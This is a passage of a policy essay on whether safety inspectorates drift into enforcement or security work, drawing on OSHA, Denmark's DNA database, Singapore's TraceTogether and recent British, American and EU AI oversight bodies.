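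The federation counted 755 federal and 964 state inspectors for 2021, so the states have made up about half of the federal loss. Georgetown's Kalmanovitz Initiative, in *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*, puts the latest figure at 5.0 OSHA inspectors per million workers, the lowest in at least 45 years. This ratio evidently leaves out state inspectors. The Stand's *Fighting for workers' safety on Workers Memorial Day* (2026) puts OSHA's budget at $3.85 per worker, down from $4.37 in 2021 before adjusting for inflation.

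The AFL-CIO wants more inspectors and chooses its figures accordingly. OSHA concentrates on dangerous industries, complaints and accidents, so nobody expects it to visit every workplace in turn. Deaths from work injuries have also fallen, from about 38 a day in 1970 to about 14 a day in 2024. Safety+Health's *AFL-CIO and OSHA Commemorate Workers Memorial Day* (2026) puts the 2024 total at 5,070. But inspections do appear to work. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied workplaces that California's safety agency had picked at random for inspection, and found that injury rates fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces it had not picked.

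OSHA's responsibilities have grown over the same decades, while its capacity has shrunk. Even a legal minimum number of inspections may not keep an agency's capacity in line with its mandate. The law requires four inspections a year at every underground mine and two at every surface mine, but the AFL-CIO says the mine safety agency no longer has enough inspectors to carry them out, according to Common Dreams.

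### A Danish database that grew in one direction and stalled in another

Inspectorates are hard to compare because they differ in so many ways. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) instead compares two expansions of one system, the Danish police's DNA database. Because the database does not belong to an inspectorate, the study bears more directly on function creep than on mandate creep.

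The Danish parliament approved the DNA database in 2000 for serious crimes such as murder, rape and arson, so police could not register burglars in it. But the law let them store unidentified DNA from any crime scene, and a new technique could extract a profile from the saliva on a cigarette butt. Police on the island of Bornholm began collecting butts and bottles that burglars left behind. Early in 2001 one suspect's DNA matched four stored traces, and police eventually charged him with 44 counts of burglary and theft.

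Other districts copied the method. By 2004 the database held more unidentified profiles from burglaries than profiles of all other kinds combined, and police in Copenhagen were using it against cannabis dealers. In 2005 parliament changed the law so that police could register burglars and most other people charged with crimes punishable by prison. By 2017 the database held profiles of more than 110,000 people.

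The EU's plan to expand police DNA searches stalled. It was meant to link the databases of all EU countries so that each police force could search the others automatically. The plan became EU law in 2008, with a deadline of August 2011. Some countries had no database, and some governments struggled to find a majority for the necessary laws. Laboratories had tested different parts of the genome, which raised the risk of false matches, and much of the software was incompatible. Denmark was still not fully connected when Bøge and Lauritsen wrote. They conclude that creep can be "hard work", because somebody has to align laws, equipment and people.

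One local force could start the burglary scheme without a new law and needed only the national police to store the profiles, whereas the link needed many governments and laboratories to cooperate. That may be why the quiet change moved faster than the one politicians had openly agreed. The delay was temporary, though. In 2024 the EU adopted a wider scheme that also covers facial images, so a researcher who ended their study in 2017 would have recorded a failure, while a later researcher might not.

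### What separates growth from decline

Organised opposition is the clearest difference between the cases. Mill owners, boiler insurers and aircraft makers lobby legislatures, unlike food fraudsters and abusive gangmasters. Industries also offered to do some of the inspecting themselves, which appeals to a government short of money. By contrast, police forces and prosecutors stood to gain when food crime officers and labour inspectors took on criminal work.

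Bank examiners are an exception to this pattern, since their powers grew even though banks lobby as hard as anyone. Disasters don't explain which inspectorates drift and which weaken either. Horse meat in lasagne led to a crime unit, while hundreds of boiler deaths led only to a power to hold inquiries.

The comparison is weak because it rests on about a dozen well-known cases, and explanations are easy to find once the outcomes are known. Some bodies also belong in both groups. The FAA handed work to Boeing in the same period that airports began using its safety signal for billing, and at least five of the 13 British bodies that lost access to communications data later regained it. A small budget, like that of the US government's AI testing centre, does not guarantee a small mandate, because the Victorian emigration officers and OSHA both gained duties faster than staff.

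To measure how often inspectorates drift or weaken, researchers would need to list every inspectorate founded in several countries over a fixed period, including those since abolished, before looking at what became of each one. For each year, they would record any change in an inspectorate's subject matter, its powers, how its information was used and who received it, along with who decided on the change and whether a legislature debated it. They would also record the number of inspectors and visits, so that a body with wide powers and no staff did not count as strong. They would need to read agencies' memoranda as well as statutes.

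If 20 of 100 inspectorates in a random sample had drifted, the true rate would probably lie between 13% and 29%, compared with between 3% and 56% if 2 of 10 had. Older bodies have had longer to drift, so researchers should report the rate per year of existence as well as the overall rate.

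## Does drift cost an inspectorate its trust?

Even if few inspectorates drift, those that do may lose the help of people who report dangers to them. Inspectors rely on that help because they can visit only a small fraction of workplaces. *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) reports that workers' complaints led to 19% of OSHA's inspections between 2006 and 2016. At the Wage and Hour Division, which enforces the American minimum wage, complaints led to 78% of inspections in 2004.

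"Trust" can refer to at least three things, which researchers measure differently: what the public says in surveys, whether people and firms report problems, and whether they comply with the rules. These measures can diverge. A roofer might tell a pollster that safety inspectors do a good job but never call one, because he worries about who else would find out. His employer might despise the inspectors but obey them because the fines are large. A fall in reports is especially hard to interpret, since workplaces may have become safer or workers may have become more afraid to report problems.

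### Deportations and safety complaints

Grittner and Johnson studied what happened to safety complaints when another part of the American government began to deport more people. When local police book someone into a jail, they send the person's fingerprints to the FBI. Under a programme called Secure Communities, the FBI began forwarding those fingerprints to the Department of Homeland Security. The department's Immigration and Customs Enforcement agency (ICE) could then ask the jail to hold the person for deportation. The programme started in Harris County, Texas, in October 2008 and covered every county by January 2013.

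Because counties joined at different times, the researchers could compare them. They took agriculture, construction and manufacturing in each county from 2003 to 2016, and counted the inspections that followed a complaint. As a measure of injuries, they counted inspections that followed a serious accident, meaning one that killed a worker or put at least three in hospital. In simplified form, they estimated

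complaints = a × programme + b × programme × Hispanic share + controls.

The controls account for lasting differences between places, yearly changes in each industry and region, and the number of people employed. The key number, b, is the change in complaints in an entirely Hispanic workforce minus the change in one with no Hispanic workers. The researchers focused on Hispanic workers, including citizens, because they are more likely than others to live with someone ICE could deport.

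Grittner and Johnson ran the analysis twice, the second time without smaller local industries, for which their workforce figures were less reliable.

| Effect of the programme | Local industries with at least 96 workers | Local industries with at least 500 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints, entirely Hispanic workforce compared with none | −18% | −32% |
| Complaints, fifth with the highest Hispanic share compared with the rest | −9% | −14% |
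| Injuries, entirely Hispanic workforce compared with none | +16% | +30% |
| Injuries, fifth with the highest Hispanic share compared with the rest | +4% | +7% |

Complaints did not change noticeably where there were no Hispanic workers. Elsewhere, complaints fell but injuries rose, which suggests that complaints had not fallen because workplaces had become safer. The researchers think employers realised that their workers were less likely to complain and took less care over safety. Inspectors also found more violations at workplaces with more Hispanic workers after the programme began.

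Neither effect appeared at workplaces with a union. A union can help members complain anonymously, which fits the idea that fear was the cause. But unions also make workplaces safer in other ways, so this contrast is weaker evidence for fear than it looks.

The largest percentages are for a local industry with only Hispanic workers, and there were none in the data. In the fifth of local industries with the highest Hispanic share, the average share was about 35%, so the smaller figures are closer to what happened. All the percentages are rough, because the statistical method works best with large counts, and the average local industry had only 1.4 complaint inspections and 0.4 accident inspections a year. Injuries also fell by about 5% where there were no Hispanic workers, perhaps because the programme reduced employment in risky jobs, and this fall accounts for part of the gap in injuries.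 The fall in complaints is the firmer result. A later version of the study, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021), reports effects in the same directions.

The main difficulty in applying this study to drift is that OSHA did not drift. It gained no immigration powers, and the fingerprints came from jails. The study therefore measures how fear of one agency spread to another. Workers who stop calling an inspectorate that has kept to its task would presumably be even more reluctant to call one that gives names to ICE. But the result also suggests that an information firewall around OSHA would not have prevented the drop in complaints, because frightened people may not know, or believe, that it exists.

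### The same programme and crime

Gonçalves and Jacome found a similar pattern with crime victims. In their study, Secure Communities made Hispanic victims less likely to report crimes to the police and increased the number of crimes against Hispanic people. According to a summary of their work for the Cato Institute, Hispanic people's risk of becoming victims rose by 16%.

The total number of reported crimes stayed the same because crime rose while the share that residents reported fell. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 burglaries a year and residents report 50 of them. If burglaries rise to 116 and residents still report 50, the police see no change, although the share reported has dropped from 50% to 43%. An inspectorate that only counts the complaints it receives could miss a loss of trust in the same way.

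Nik Theodore's *Insecure Communities* (2013) also provides evidence on this programme, from a telephone survey of 2,004 Latino adults in four large counties. Of these, 44% said they would be less likely to contact the police after a crime, for fear that officers would ask about their immigration status or that of people they knew. Even among those born in the United States, 28% said so. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour towards the police, so their answers support the complaint data but do not show how they regarded OSHA.

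Compliance also got worse. Johnson told Lazare (2026), in *How Trump's Immigration Crackdown Chills Organizing and Erodes Conditions for All Workers*, that after the programme began, minimum-wage violations rose by over 100% for Hispanic workers and roughly 40% for others. The harm apparently spread to people with no reason to fear deportation, perhaps because employers who expect no complaints can underpay everyone.

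CLASP (2026), an American anti-poverty group, argues that workers are again becoming afraid to challenge violations because of recent immigration policy. This may well be right, but recent complaint counts would be a poor test of it. OSHA has also become less active, so workers might stop complaining because they doubt that an inspector will come, rather than because they are afraid. The agency brought 35% fewer cases in the first nine months of the current Trump administration than in the same period of earlier administrations, according to an analysis cited by Senator Warren's office (2026).

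### The safety meeting that did not exist

Workers sometimes have a more direct reason to avoid safety officials. In July 2005, immigration officials posted fliers at Seymour Johnson Air Force Base in North Carolina calling immigrant construction workers to a mandatory safety meeting. Greenhouse reported in the *New York Times* article *Immigration Sting Puts 2 U.S. Agencies at Odds* that the workers thought OSHA was running the meeting. The immigration officials arrested 48 people.

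The Labor Department, OSHA's parent agency, had been offering training to immigrant workers because so many were being hurt. It was "not pleased" that immigration agents had posed as OSHA trainers to arrest workers, according to EHS Today's *Immigration Agents, Posing as OSHA Trainers, Arrest Workers* (2005). In October, five senators questioned the tactic, according to ISHN's *Senators say immigration arrest ploy deters safety efforts* (2005). By February 2006, ICE was calling the operation a mistake, but safety professionals were still worried. One of them, Dobson, told Claims Journal (2006) that such tactics would largely waste the extra $2.6 million the president had just requested for OSHA's work with employers and Hispanic workers.

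In late March 2006, more than eight months after the arrests, ICE said it had stopped using health and safety programmes as a ruse. An OSHA official told the trade magazine ISHN that the tactic "undermines the credibility of the department".

Grittner and Johnson plotted safety complaints in North Carolina before and after the arrests. Complaints dropped substantially at workplaces with many Hispanic workers and hardly changed at workplaces with few. This pattern is consistent with the news having frightened people. But the evidence covers one event in one state, and the graph alone cannot rule out some other change in the industries where Hispanic workers were concentrated.

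Another agency had used OSHA's name, much as American technicians used UNSCOM's cameras to hide antennas, so OSHA had not drifted here either. A narrow mandate could not have prevented this, because the agents needed only a flier and the name of an agency workers were willing to meet.

Employers can exploit the same fear without the government's help. In 2011, after warehouse workers complained to California's safety agency about heat, managers threatened to call immigration authorities. Ellen Widess, who ran the agency, asked federal officials not to act while the complaints were open, and she says they agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Immigration crackdown could deter workers from reporting hazards, advocates warn* (2025) also describes an investigation in Georgia after liquid nitrogen killed six people at a poultry plant. Immigrant workers received temporary protection from deportation,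 and the head of a local workers' rights group says this was critical to persuading them to talk to investigators.

Both of those accounts come from people on the workers' side, but there is broader evidence that protecting people who speak up makes workplaces safer. In most American states, employers could once fire a worker for nearly any reason. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found that injuries fell substantially in states that made an exception for workers who claimed compensation for an injury or exposed wrongdoing. It attributes 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to the spread of this exception.

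### TraceTogether

Singapore's TraceTogether, a contact-tracing system for COVID-19, is a case of a government putting safety information to an unrelated use. It involved no inspections, but it depended on people trusting the government with sensitive data. An app or token used Bluetooth to record which other users were nearby. The record stayed on the device, encrypted, and was deleted automatically after 25 days.

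In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said the government would use TraceTogether data "purely" for contact tracing, as the newsletter We, The Citizens recalled. On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use it. Another minister, Desmond Tan, replied that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data for a criminal investigation (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). The police had already obtained the data in one murder case.

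Balakrishnan explained himself to parliament the next day. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," he said, according to *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021). He argued that it would be unreasonable to put any class of data entirely out of reach of the police when lives are at stake, and pointed out that police could already demand phone and bank records on the same legal basis.

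This case is hard to classify under the test for creep. The police used a power they had long had, which does not usually count as creep. But the public had agreed to a different arrangement, because a minister had described the system without mentioning that power. People who installed the app because of his promise had no reason to check the criminal code.

After a public outcry, parliament passed a law on 2 February. It limited police use of contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape, according to Siew (2021), in *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good but government needs to*. The law also confirmed that police could use the data for some criminal cases. Parliament did debate this use, though late, which answers part of Koops's objection to function creep.

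The measured effect on use looks tiny. In the month before the law passed, 350 people asked the government to delete their data, according to Mothership (2021). Participation was 78% when Balakrishnan spoke in January. He later told parliament in a written answer that it had reached about 92% of people over the age of six by the end of April, and that only 1,155 users had asked to leave the programme.

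There was also no obvious rush to leave TraceTogether. *Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme* (Teo, 2022) reports an average of 370 requests a month from January 2021 to April 2022, so the number in the month after the disclosure was about average. The comparison is imperfect because some later requests may have come from people who thought the pandemic was nearly over.

These figures are weak evidence about trust, however, because people could not easily refuse. CSIS's *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* noted that the government planned to require TraceTogether in 2021 for entering places such as workplaces and schools. Someone who disliked the police using the data might keep the app to get into the office, then switch off Bluetooth on the way home. Some users said they would use it less, according to RSIS's *Some TraceTogether Users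 Upset with Govt's Revelation on Police Access to Data* (2021), but this was press reporting, which doesn't show how many followed through.

Some people were already worried about tracking before the disclosure. In a poll reported by the South China Morning Post (2020), 45% of respondents had heard of TraceTogether but not downloaded it, mainly because they did not want the government to trace their movements. Measuring how the disclosure changed opinion would require polls that asked similar people the same question before and after January 2021. Without them, the case shows only that a government can break a promise about data and keep nearly all of its users if it also makes the system hard to avoid, which a safety agency that relies on workers to phone it cannot do.

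### Tougher enforcement of the safety rule

The record is better when an inspectorate uses its powers more forcefully for its own purpose. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected Californian workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen, and found 9.4% fewer injuries at the inspected workplaces. The random selection makes this strong evidence, because inspectors otherwise often visit after an accident, which makes inspected firms hard to compare with others.

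Levine (2012) told a committee of the House of Representatives that injury compensation costs were also 26% lower at the inspected workplaces, and that the researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or the firms' survival. Brad Hammock, an employers' lawyer, said in *The evidence is in* that it would be a bigger story if enforcement had no effect. His point is fair, but critics had long claimed that inspectors cause job losses, and this study does not support that claim.

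Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) examined the effect of press releases that OSHA began issuing in 2009 about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount, usually $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. Employers just above the cutoff are probably much like those just below it, except for the press release. If the neighbouring employers of the two groups later differ, the publicity is likely the cause.

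Johnson found that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries fell too. He calculated that OSHA would need about 210 inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The press releases were considerably harsher on the firms they named and gave information about them to their neighbours, customers and workers, who had not been recipients before, but the purpose was still workplace safety.

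Neither study measured what workers or employers thought of OSHA. Enforcement evidently protects people, which gives them good reason to support it, but it would take surveys to find out whether they do. The employers may have complied only because they feared bad publicity.

### Which change does the damage

On this evidence, using safety information for unrelated purposes does more harm than enforcing safety rules more strictly. The comparison is unusually direct for OSHA, because its press releases about violations overlapped in time with Secure Communities. Nearby employers complied better after the releases. Secure Communities, which a separate agency ran, made contact with the government more dangerous for immigrants, and workers then complained less and injuries rose. Iran gives a similar reason for keeping IAEA inspectors out, though it has other motives too.

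The case is not conclusive. Johnson worked on most of these workplace studies, so independent researchers should repeat them. Nobody has measured complaints before and after an inspectorate itself started passing workers' details to immigration officers or the police. An International Labour Organization convention restricts extra duties that would compromise labour inspectors, but its drafters had to rely on judgement because no such studies existed.

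The purpose of an enforcement action may also matter less than whom it hurts. A worker who reports a broken guard has nothing to fear from a large fine, because her employer pays it, but she does have something to fear if the inspectorate tells ICE where she lives. An employer who reports his own near miss and is fined for it may keep quiet next time, even though the fine served only safety. For this reason, aviation authorities promise limited protection from punishment to people who report their own mistakes. An inspectorate can therefore lose its sources without drifting if it punishes the people it needs to hear from.

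## Have today's AI oversight bodies already moved toward security and enforcement?

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and by June 2025 both had dropped the word "safety" from their names. Neither gained any power over AI companies in that time. But in 2026 American departments that already had such powers began to use them on AI companies, while the American institute struggled to keep a director.

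### Britain's institute changes its name

The British institute's original aim was to reduce the chance that rapid advances in AI would take the country, and humanity, by surprise. Its staff test advanced models and study the harm they could do. The government said at the outset that the institute was not a regulator. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own, so it cannot order a company to hand over a model or withdraw one. Companies let its staff test their models voluntarily.

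On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would do research with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the exclusion of bias.

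Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. Most of it did not, since staff had tested from the beginning whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons-making. But fraud and child abuse are ordinary police matters, so the work did shift somewhat towards crime.

Studying how criminals use AI is still different from investigating criminals. A researcher who finds that a model writes convincing scam messages is studying the model. She would be doing police work if she searched real users' conversations for scammers and sent their names to the police. No public information suggests that the team does this.

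A minister announced the change openly and all at once, so it was not mandate creep. Parliament voted on neither the change nor the institute's creation. The institute has no statute setting out its purpose, so a later minister could redirect it with another speech. But a company that disliked the new direction could stop sharing its models, whereas a factory owner cannot turn away an HSE inspector.

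### The American centre and its three names

The American institute, which was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), worked on security from early on. Its 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In November 2024, it set up a group with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others to test models for dangers to national security.

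In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department presented the change as a retreat from regulation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. Yet CAISI would also coordinate with the defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies. By March 2026, its focus areas included tracking competition with China over AI and protecting American AI from adversaries, according to slides from NIST (2026). Both tasks concern rival countries more than the safety of models.

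The third name means much less. On 29 September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. CAISI then became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The opening sentence of its mission changed only in the center's name and the switch from "AI" to "SI". The old version is still in Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*.

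NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also looks for hidden backdoors in foreign systems and argues abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The list includes no power to compel or punish anyone. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported in June that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the centre test their models before and after release.

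The centre has little capacity. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One director served for a few days in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August Congress began asking why.

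That halt is not total. NIST has listed, under the CAISSI name, a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and the centre's page includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. But the public can't learn from either how safe an American model is.

In October, Reuters reported that three senior CAISI officials would start reporting to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the reason was problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. If the critics are right, the change would weaken the centre without moving it toward enforcement.

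### The June 2026 export controls

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It calls for a classified process to measure how capable AI models are at cyberattacks, and lets the NSA's director decide which are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order gives NIST's director a consulting role in designing the process, but does not list him among the officials to be consulted on each decision. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

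Ten days later, on 12 June, the government issued a directive barring all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its national security export controls, and that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

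Anthropic and the US government describe the reason differently. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government seemed to be worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that a demonstration had found a few minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). These accounts don't show outsiders how dangerous the technique was. The government has since lifted the controls.

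The Commerce Department has controlled exports for decades, so using that power is not mandate creep. But in this case a rule about foreigners had the effect of a product recall, and it responded to concern about the sort of problem CAISI tests for. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but does not name the agency. Nobody has shown that those tests led to the directive.

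In October, when asked whether the controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, Michael endorsed that broader use and cited past limits on exporting encryption. That precedent helps him less than it seems to, because the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over those limits in the 1990s and a federal court held that they violated Bernstein's freedom of speech. The government loosened the limits in 2000, before the courts had finally settled the case.

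Export controls meant to keep foreigners away from a dangerous model would serve a different purpose if officials used them to punish a company that will not cooperate. Mahoney and Thelen call this kind of change conversion. So far, Michael has only said that it could happen.

### A task force led by the intelligence director

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI. The chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies. The vice-chairs are Michael; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, which is reportedly investigating OpenAI; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

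Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. It then had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to report to Trump. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter covers civil liberties and the effects of excessive regulation as well as cybersecurity. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches.

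*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. But that same week, the Force's leaders told AI companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action would "not be tolerated". Michael is to build the system companies will use to report incidents.

The Force's role has grown a little since then. In late September, six AI companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside reviews. Just after the Force was announced, El Cronista noted that nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord. By mid-October, Clayton and Cairncross were due to run a working group on the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the Force met the companies on 3 December to set dates.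 The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. These promises are still voluntary, and two months is too short to show gradual growth.

The Justice Department's role changed more sharply. The department's memo of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), set up a group whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws (quoted in Lee, 2026). A second memo, dated 13 October and announced on 5 November, created a Super Intelligence Task Force. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, the new task force absorbed the earlier group's staff and open matters. It organises the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, and its members include the FBI and the National Security Division.

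Lawyers who began the year challenging state laws may therefore end it helping to coordinate criminal cases. The attorney general made the whole change in one decision and published it, so this is not mandate creep. The earlier group was also not a safety inspectorate. A memo cannot create new crimes, but it can add procedure. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI investigation and before they file charges or settle. According to National Law Review, this will tend to slow investigations, although the memo says it should not and lets prosecutors skip notification in emergencies.

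The task force is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. A company that reports a breach through Michael's system may therefore wonder whether prosecutors will read the report. None of the six functions in the memo limits how prosecutors could use the report.

### Creep or transfer?

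By late 2026, several American bodies shared the work of finding dangerous AI models and doing something about them.

| Task | Who does it | What it can do to an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models by agreement | CAISSI | Nothing without the company's consent |
| Deciding which models have dangerous cyber abilities | The NSA's director | Designate a model, which does not oblige the company to get a licence |
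| Restricting foreigners' access to a model | The Commerce Department, through export controls | Order the company to cut off access |
| Coordinating policy and following up the accord | The Super Intelligence Force | Warn the company, set dates with it and advise the president |
| Prosecuting misuse | The Justice Department | Investigate and charge it under existing law |

CAISI's subject matter has moved towards national security and competition with China, but it has not become an enforcement body. It still has no powers, and it now has less control over its own work. The larger change was that important decisions about dangerous models moved to agencies that already had security or enforcement powers. Some of this work may never have belonged to CAISI, because the NSA knows far more about cyberattacks and had helped to test models since 2024.

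The transfer resembles what happened to airport screening after September 2001, when Congress passed over the FAA and created a new agency by law. With AI, however, the president and his officials acted through orders, memos and a letter to one company, and Congress has not voted on the whole arrangement. The four questions in the test for creep apply to one body at a time, so they can miss a change that officials have spread across five bodies. For the whole task of checking AI models, the answer to the last question is the same as for the imaginary lift inspectorate, because the legislature never debated the change as a whole.

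A transfer could also reduce trust in the testers as much as creep would. When immigration officers began deporting more people, workers complained less to OSHA, although OSHA played no part in the deportations. AI companies might likewise share less with CAISI if they fear another letter from the Commerce Department. There is little evidence either way. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came before the June directive, so they don't show how companies reacted to it. By August OpenAI was asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, but it was not the company that had to withdraw its models.

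### Too much discretion or too little oversight

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government has given companies more and more duties while leaving its own power undefined. It says that no specific statute or threshold determines when officials may pull a model from the market, and that officials need not publish their reasons, so companies have no effective way to appeal. It says a president could punish a company for a model he considered "too woke", or for failing to cooperate, and call it a safety measure. Cato also suggests that agreements reached under such a threat are not really voluntary.

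Cato somewhat overstates the lack of law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government broad authority over exports, and a company can still bring a constitutional claim, as Bernstein did. But the Act exempts export-control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, and Congress did not write it with recalls of AI models in mind. Anthropic, which made a similar complaint, thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

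Other critics think there is too little oversight. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said the administration "has resisted meaningful safeguards", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Representative Lori Trahan said the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. The Associated Press (AP) pointed out that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the AP that self-policing weakens independent checks. He also said that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and draws attention away from privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

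These complaints can both be valid, since officials may be able to withdraw a model on a Friday evening without having any duty to test the next one. A statute could address both by requiring tests and setting conditions for withdrawal, though Cato would probably want a narrower statute than Warner would.

The Trump administration argues that light rules are why American AI leads the world. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the previous administration's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". Trump says that companies understand they have to police themselves and that the existing criminal and civil justice system can deal with bad conduct, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). The Cabinet was also "fiercely divided" over AI, according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new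 AI playbook* (2026), which gave officials a practical reason to create a coordinating body. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported that preventing overregulation was one of the task force's purposes.

Relying on existing law avoids creating a new inspectorate whose mandate might later expand. A ban on hacking, for example, applies to everyone, and the courts interpret it. But prosecutors usually act after the harm is done. The June directive also does not fit the administration's description of its own approach, because it was an export-control measure aimed at a single company, with no trial or public hearing beforehand.

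### The European Union's powers

The European Commission has more power over AI companies than either institute does, but legislators gave it that power before it had any models to supervise. The EU's 2024 AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for these models. The European Parliament and national governments added the rules during negotiations, after ChatGPT had made such models famous, and Parliament approved the final text by 523 votes to 46.

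Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. Its staff can demand documents, test a model themselves and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

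The Act set the timetable for these powers two years before they took effect in August 2026, so their arrival is not mandate creep. The Act also excludes military and national security uses, so the Commission has no obvious route into intelligence work. Information could still be shared more widely than a developer expects, because the Act requires officials to keep what they learn confidential but leaves in place any duty to provide information under a member country's criminal law. Singapore's police used a similar criminal law to obtain contact-tracing data.

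## Would a body that monitors computing power drift?

No government appears to have founded an inspectorate for computing power, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, already does part of the job. It has restricted who abroad may buy advanced AI chips since 2022, and in November 2026 it also restricted who may rent them. BIS's rules are the closest thing to a record of how a body that monitors computing power changes over time.

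Regulators are interested in computing power because it is the easiest ingredient of AI to find and count. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Chips are also easier to track than algorithms, which anyone can copy onto a memory stick.

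### What it would know

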